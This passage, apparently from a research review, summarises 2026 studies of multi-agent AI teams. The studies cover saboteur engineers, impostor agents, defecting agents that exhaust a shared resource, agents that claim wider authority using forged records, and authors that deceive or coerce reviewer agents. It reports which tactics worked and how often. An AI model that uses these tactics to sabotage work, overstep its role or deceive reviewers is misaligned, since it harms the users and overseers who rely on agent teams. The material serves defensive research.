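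The rates without defences are probably higher than a typical system would have, because Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among three models for each attack and reworked failed texts until more of them got past the system prompts. They did not rework texts to get past the new defences, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than the last row shows. The three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) all date from 2024, so the experiment does not show how often a team of current models would leave its roles.

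### Teammates that misbehave

Vaid found that an agent can pick up cheating from a teammate even when no one is attacking the team. A deliberately harmful teammate is a different problem, because it may be following its own role prompt perfectly.

McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, tested the effect of a hostile role in a simplified version of MetaGPT. A product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer worked in turn on 164 short Python problems. In half of the runs, the researchers replaced the engineer's role description with instructions to introduce subtle faults, without telling the other agents. A quality-assurance agent wrote a report at the end, but no agent acted on it, so the engineer's code was final.

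The table shows the share of problems solved by teams running on Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes. The teams in the last two columns also had a "fixer" that could rewrite the code if the quality-assurance agent reported a fault.

| Parameters | Honest engineer | Saboteur | Honest engineer, with fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| 4 billion | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
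| 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The larger models did more damage because they were better at carrying out their assigned roles. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, although the loss was slightly smaller at 27 billion parameters (24 points) than at 12 billion (27 points).

The fixer almost eliminated the harm, whereas the TeamBench reviewers approved half of the failing work. The problems were short, which probably explains much of the difference. A 27-billion-parameter model that solves 98% of them could rewrite the function from scratch, but in a large project the fixer would have to find the fault first. The saboteur also followed a fixed description and never tried to talk the others out of their objections. McAllister and colleagues tested no model above 27 billion parameters.

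Honest teammates may not act as independent checks when an impostor argues for its proposals. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), an impostor proposed moves to three honest agents in a chess team. The three rarely split: all of them rejected its move in 69% of 4,644 turns and all accepted it in 25%. Once two had agreed, the third usually followed. Most of the accepted moves did little damage, so watching for bad play would not have exposed the impostor.

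A harmful teammate can also ruin a shared task without producing any faulty work. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) had four agents manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. In each round, the agents negotiated and then decided how much to take. One agent was uncooperative in one of six ways, for example by being greedy, making threats or taking too much because it feared a shortage. Human raters recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs. Any of the six behaviours could exhaust the resource within one to seven rounds.

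This reliability depended on more than a simple role prompt. Before each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several plans for how much the agent should take and what it should say in every round. The program chose the most effective plan, put it in the agent's prompt and revised it after each round. Under this full procedure, the team kept only 16% of its baseline score on a combined measure of stability, compared with about half when the agent had a single plan with no selection or revision. By comparison, when Keluskar and colleagues gave agents only a hostile persona, the damage varied considerably by model and task.

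Teams running on GPT-5-mini still lasted all 12 rounds in 20% of runs with an uncooperative agent. Teams running on some other models often failed even when every agent cooperated. With Llama-3.3-70B, cooperative teams lasted all 12 rounds in only 20% of runs. Only the two GPT models lasted all 12 rounds in every cooperative run, so their results give the clearest measure of the harm an uncooperative agent causes.

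As a defence, Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried using language models to detect the uncooperative agents. The models detected some uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others. A program could instead cap how much each agent may take, which would limit the damage from uncooperative agents even if nobody identified them.

### Claims of authority

A message can also mislead an agent about who is entitled to decide. ATC's stress tests included honest mistakes of this kind. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that deliberately claim a wider role.

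One experiment used a team with a supervisor and nine specialists, each with its own tools. If the user asks to send Bob a greeting, for example, the supervisor should involve only the messaging agent. In the attack, another specialist, such as the payment agent, claims that its role has expanded and asks to take part in such tasks. The researchers counted how often that specialist took part in later tasks outside its assigned role.

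| Model running all the agents | Claim alone | Claim with forged records |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1% | 53% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 16% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 16% | 63% |
| Kimi-K3 | 52% | 69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83% | 85% |

Forged records of past work raised the rate for most models, especially those that had resisted the unsupported claim. When the attacker made an unsupported claim, teams still completed at least 96% of tasks, so users would have had little reason to notice it. In most successful attacks, the supervisor gave the task to the malicious agent, which passed it on to the right specialist and reported the result. The malicious agent needed no forbidden tools to take over part of the supervisor's decision right and see information that was not meant for it.

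Extra instructions and restricted communication did not consistently reduce the risk across models and attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system itself has to enforce what each agent may do. For instance, the program could refuse to send a task to an agent whose role does not cover it.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) reports a closer test of claims of authority. A coordinator had to prepare a brief but had no permission to publish it, and another agent pressed it to request publication. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a very small model. The coordinator requested publication in all 60 cases, with or without a claim of authority. Because the rate was already 100% without the claim, this result does not show that the model resists such claims.

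Unauthorised requests rose from 43% to 97% when the other agent reminded the coordinator of an earlier agreement and cited it as a reason to go ahead. The coordinator had agreed only to prepare the brief and obtain a review, and the agreement and permissions were the same with and without the reminder.

Boots also tested two defences. Showing the coordinator where each report came from raised the rate of violations from 48% to 76%. Adding validated evidence and telling the coordinator to check that evidence and the limits of its own permission reduced the rate to 15%, without lowering success on legitimate tasks by more than the five points allowed in advance. Every sender in this experiment was genuine, so the coordinator could not judge whether a request was allowed by knowing who sent it. Under all the defences, a separate permission check in the program stopped unauthorised requests from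 being carried out.

### From ordinary errors to deliberate pressure

A reviewer that catches honest mistakes may still approve the same mistakes when the author defends them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reviewers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemma 4 31B. The reviewers judged data-protection proposals, code and research reports against written rules, and every submission had a fault that justified rejecting it. In some runs the author just submitted the work, and in others its prompt told it to win approval through persuasion, deception or coercion.

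The approval rate rose by 31 to 36 percentage points when the author was told to deceive, by 18 to 19 when it was told to persuade, and by 6 to 15 when it was told to coerce. Each range spans two estimates, one from all runs and one from only the runs in which the author used the assigned method. Some of the increase may come from repeated attempts, because an author with these instructions could try again after a rejection, while ordinary runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

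Reviewers handled threats much better than lies. When they rejected work after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually said it had no bearing on their decision. In some code reviews, however, the author made claims about how the software would be deployed that neither agent could check, and the reviewer repeated them as facts. Smith and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to open pressure does little to predict its resistance to deception. They did not test a defence.

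This result is consistent with the fixer's success against sabotage. The saboteur's faults were in the code, where another agent could find them, while the deceptive authors also made claims about things outside the code. Resistance to ordinary errors therefore seems more likely to extend to hostile or misleading input when the reviewer can check everything its decision depends on.

Recent models rarely check other agents' claims unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6. The paper found no case in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to test another agent's factual claim, although automated tagging may have missed some. In one software release, a security agent marked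 a malicious package as blocked, but the release engineer shipped it anyway because nothing enforced the decision.

### Do stronger models hold their roles better?

More capable models seem to carry out their role prompts better, but they are not reliably better at judging which messages should change those roles. The larger Qwen models were more effective as both saboteurs and fixers. In the tests of claimed authority, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted an unsupported claim far more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

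Training can also make a model refuse a harmful role. When Smith and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to coerce a reviewer, it refused in 95% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in nearly all of theirs. All three were capable models, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. Such refusals help a designer if an attacker has rewritten the role prompt, but a model may also decline a role assigned for a legitimate test.

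None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, and none tested successive generations of a model with the same role and attacks.
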